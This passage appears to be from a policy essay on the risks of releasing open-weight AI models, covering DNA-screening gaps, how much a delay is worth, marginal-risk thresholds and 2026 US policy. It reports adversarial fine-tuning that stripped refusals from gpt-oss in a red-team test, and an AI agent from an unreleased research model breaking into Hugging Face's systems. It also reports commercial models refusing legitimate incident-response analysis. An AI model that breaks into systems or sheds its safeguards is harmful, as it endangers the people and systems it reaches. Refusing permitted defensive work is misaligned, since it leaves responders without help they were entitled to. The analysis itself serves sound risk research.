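Even this overstates the protection that the present arrangement gives, because it assumes that offenders choose suppliers at random. Someone who knows which companies don't screen will go to one of them. Screening gives almost no protection against such a person until nearly every supplier takes part, so voluntary screening by most of the industry mainly stops careless offenders.

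Governments have been slow to close this gap through law. In the United States, a 2024 framework required recipients of federal research money, but not other buyers, to buy only from companies that screen. An executive order of May 2025 called for a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission went further in December 2025 by proposing mandatory screening in its Biotech Act, but the act will not bind companies until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it.

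Benchtop synthesisers are a second gap because they let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of placing an order that a supplier would check. Manufacturers can build screening into the machine and verify who buys it. But the owner controls the machine and may try to disable the screening, just as users of open-weight models can try to remove their safeguards. A machine that has to contact its manufacturer before each job would be harder to tamper with, though laboratories doing confidential work might object to sharing their sequences.

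Screening also can't stop someone who already has the material, or who uses AI only for advice on handling it. It covers one step that many biological projects require. Open models don't reduce the share of orders that reach a screening company, but they could lead more people to try to place orders.

### Vaccines, clean air and early warning

Public-health defences work later still, once a disease is spreading. Good ventilation and air filters remove airborne particles whether or not anyone has identified the germ, so redesigning a germ to evade DNA screening doesn't make them less effective. Testing waste water can reveal an outbreak before many people have seen a doctor, if the test looks for a wide range of organisms and not just familiar ones. Vaccines may need redesigning for each new threat. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the first fully tested vaccine was authorised almost 11 months after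 the virus's genetic sequence was published, and an international effort aims to cut this to 100 days. AI may speed up the design, but trials, manufacturing and distribution take most of the time. An attacker's choice of model doesn't affect how well a filter or vaccine works, although a more capable model could help cause an outbreak that is larger or harder to treat.

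## Which safeguards deserve investment if some only buy time?

Defences outside the model most deserve investment, because they work whichever model an attacker uses. Safeguards that only delay misuse are worth paying for mainly when someone uses the delay to finish a lasting defence. Researchers disagree about how to divide the money and whether developers should withhold some models altogether.

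### What a delay is worth

A simple model makes the choice easier to think about:

benefit = months of delay × expected harm avoided per month + value of lasting defences completed in that time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals using a new open model would do $20 million of damage a month through flaws in one widely used program. A safeguard stops them for six months, which avoids $120 million of damage. If the program's makers use those months to rewrite its weakest part, later damage falls by $15 million a month for the three years the program stays in use, which avoids another $540 million.

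| Invented case | Damage avoided during the delay | Value of the lasting defence | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite ready after six months | $120 million | $540 million | $660 million |
| No rewrite | $120 million | $0 | $120 million |

If the safeguard costs $200 million, including the value of the legitimate work it blocks, it pays off only with the rewrite. The $540 million counts only if the delay made the rewrite possible, for instance because the programmers would otherwise have spent those months responding to attacks. If they would have finished on the same day anyway, the delay is worth $120 million.

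The model also assumes that harm accumulates month by month, as it does with fraud. A group planning a single biological attack may carry it out six months later instead. In that case the delay alone achieves very little, but a vaccine stockpile completed in the meantime could save many lives.

A defence may not be ready in time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers a developer that gives selected defenders a model before publishing its weights. The head start succeeds if they put their protection in place before the release and before attackers find a substitute. The probability of this is:

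P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the head start in years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders need about five months on average and attackers about 13 months, so a six-month head start succeeds 60% of the time. That success rate would cut the expected value of the rewrite from $540 million to about $320 million. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, even an unlimited head start succeeds only 11% of the time. In that case, paying to speed up the defenders would help more than lengthening the delay.

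### Safeguards for open models themselves

Casper and colleagues want much more research on safeguards for open models. They list 16 open problems, ranging from choosing training data to tracking how models spread. They aim to make harmful tampering difficult enough, not impossible. Their best argument is that the field is young and results depend on the details of the method. OpenAI, for example, roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology as a similar model without that reduction. O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more thoroughly and found a large effect.

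The 2026 essay that calculated what a lasting barrier would have to cost sets a stricter test. It recommends giving low priority to methods whose circumvention cost does not grow faster than model size, unless they protect in some way other than making retraining expensive. It also recommends concentrating on large models, since safeguards on small ones will soon be trivial to undo. It argues that a few safety researchers are trying to make tampering more expensive while the whole AI industry is working to make training cheaper.

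That is a sensible way to choose between methods meant to stop a determined attacker, but it is too early to drop many of them because the existing measurements come from small models. It is a poor test for safeguards meant to deter casual misuse. Commey shows that a safeguard skilled people can remove is still worth including if the casual misuse it prevents outweighs the legitimate work it obstructs. The test also doesn't apply to the parts of Casper and colleagues' programme that don't rely on tamper resistance, such as better testing before release.

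### Using the lag to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that society should use it to train power grid operators, improve disease monitoring and stockpile protective equipment. Trying to stop a given capability from ever spreading would, in her view, become steadily more invasive and less effective, because the computing power needed to achieve that capability keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

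*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives two further reasons to invest in adaptation. Controls on who can develop or obtain a capability become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and they also hinder beneficial uses.

Toner accepts some kinds of delay. Keeping the newest models private for months lengthens the buffer, and so does forecasting dangerous capabilities. But Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking.

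A lag of four to ten months is long enough to repair a browser, but too short for much of this work, such as replacing old factory controllers or testing a new vaccine. Defenders therefore have to start preparing slow defences before even a closed model has the capability, which makes forecasting valuable. They also need money and staff to use the time they get, as the backlog of unrepaired flaws in open-source software shows.

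### Release thresholds and marginal risk

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would let developers publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. More capable models would face stricter conditions. In a later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. They also want better safeguards and a more resilient society, so they disagree with Toner more about how tightly to control releases than about what to fund.

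To set a threshold, developers need a measure of danger. They increasingly use marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond some baseline, usually what people can already do with existing models. This measure is appealing because if criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one prevents little harm and denies everybody else its benefits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

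According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines. OpenAI did so before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

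In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expert skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

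The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. The biology comparison used a version of o3 without refusals.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Usually the most capable |
| Biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
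| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated network attacks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so their comparison erred on the side of caution by making gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. But they may have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because their attack may have been weaker than a real one. They used small training sets and simple tools, and did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

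The margin was also thin, and a model no more dangerous than its rivals could still be very capable. OpenAI had already treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts on a test of practical biological know-how.

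### How each release lowers the bar for the next

Each published model becomes part of the baseline for later ones. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on an invented danger scale, and developers may publish any model that scores within five points of the best existing one. If each release scores three points higher than the last, every release is allowed, and the tenth scores 70. A fixed limit of 50 would have stopped the fourth, which scores 52.

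Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's baseline a moving target and object that the company made the decision without external oversight, although outside specialists helped with the testing. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models without presenting comparable evaluations.

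Company policies can speed up the erosion of safeguards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. If companies also count models they expect competitors to release, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

Marginal risk can also understate the risk that developers create together. If three releases each have an independent 50% chance of enabling the same disaster, the chance that at least one does so is 87.5%. Removing any one release lowers that chance to 75%, so each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds only 12.5 percentage points. Added together, the three developers' shares come to 37.5 points, less than half of the total risk.

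*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes existing AI models. Reporting risk against both baselines would be better. Comparing a release with existing models shows what withholding it would achieve, and comparing it with a world without modern AI shows how much protection society now needs.

### Whom restriction delays

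Commey points out that withholding a model delays only people who can't get the capability another way. A state agency may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software usually can't. Restriction can therefore leave defenders further behind the most capable attackers.

In Commey's baseline, a sophisticated attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after a year and a defender has a 50% chance, so a release would help defenders slightly more. If attackers were much slower to find substitutes and defenders were faster, the figures could be 82% and 22%, and a release would mainly help attackers. The best argument for restriction is that casual criminals have few substitutes, so they gain almost the full benefit of any release.

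Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31%, hosted access alone in 18%, and publishing with minimal safeguards in 7%. These shares are not probabilities. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, the share for hosted access alone rose to 32%.

A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what defenders can lose. After an AI agent compromised part of the company's systems, the response team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. According to Commey, commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. Providers could also support such analysis by giving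 verified responders emergency access. OpenAI's investigation traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own unreleased research models, so the case provides little evidence about the risks of publishing weights.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restriction can undermine safety if people have no supervised alternative. They may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unapproved tools, where nobody can monitor them. Restriction would hit poorer countries hardest, because few can train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs.

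As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees used banned AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows that evasion outweighs the misuse a restriction prevents. Gomes would instead build checks into chips, such as signed records of large training runs. These checks could help with future data centres, but existing chips would run for years without them. A record of training runs also does not stop anyone from misusing a finished model.

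### When one developer does not take part

A single developer can undo a safeguard's benefit for everyone by publishing an equally capable model without it. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of adopting the safeguard, the chance that all ten would adopt it would be only about 35%.

A safeguard in the leading open model still delays misuse until an unprotected open model catches up. If the best unprotected model is four months behind, the delay is at most four months, however hard the safeguard is to remove. The same safeguard is worth much less in a model that already trails an unprotected one, so funders should start with the few developers of the most capable open models.

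Release thresholds have the same weakness. If only American developers had to meet one, people could still download the strongest Chinese models. Defences outside the model depend less on everyone joining in. A company that ignores a software update mostly endangers itself and its customers. DNA screening is more vulnerable, because offenders can switch to a supplier that doesn't screen.

Published weights can't be recalled, but a delayed release can still go ahead later, which favours thorough testing and staged access first, even for developers who intend to publish everything. The stages need to be long enough to be useful. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service for 11 days before publishing the weights, which could reveal obvious problems but gave defenders little time to fix them. OpenAI, by contrast, took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 after announcing it in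 2019.

### What American policymakers chose in 2026

American policymakers have backed open models while seeking more control over dangerous ones. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models in July 2026. Most of the AI industry opposed this in the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

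The White House also supported defence directly in July, when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks and ranks software flaws found with AI and passes them to the government and operators of critical infrastructure. The announcement included no figures on repairs, so Gold Eagle's value is still unknown.

By December, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models inside companies, and models would have to meet government safety standards.

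The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft law would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A numerical limit like this would not loosen as competitors released more dangerous models, though officials would have to decide how likely the harm must be.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would release capable open models on a regular schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Unlike a purely voluntary standard, this would give those companies a reason to accept testing, but Chinese developers would have no such incentive.

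Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If open models trail closed ones by four to ten months, they would probably match today's best closed models well before the 18 months were up.
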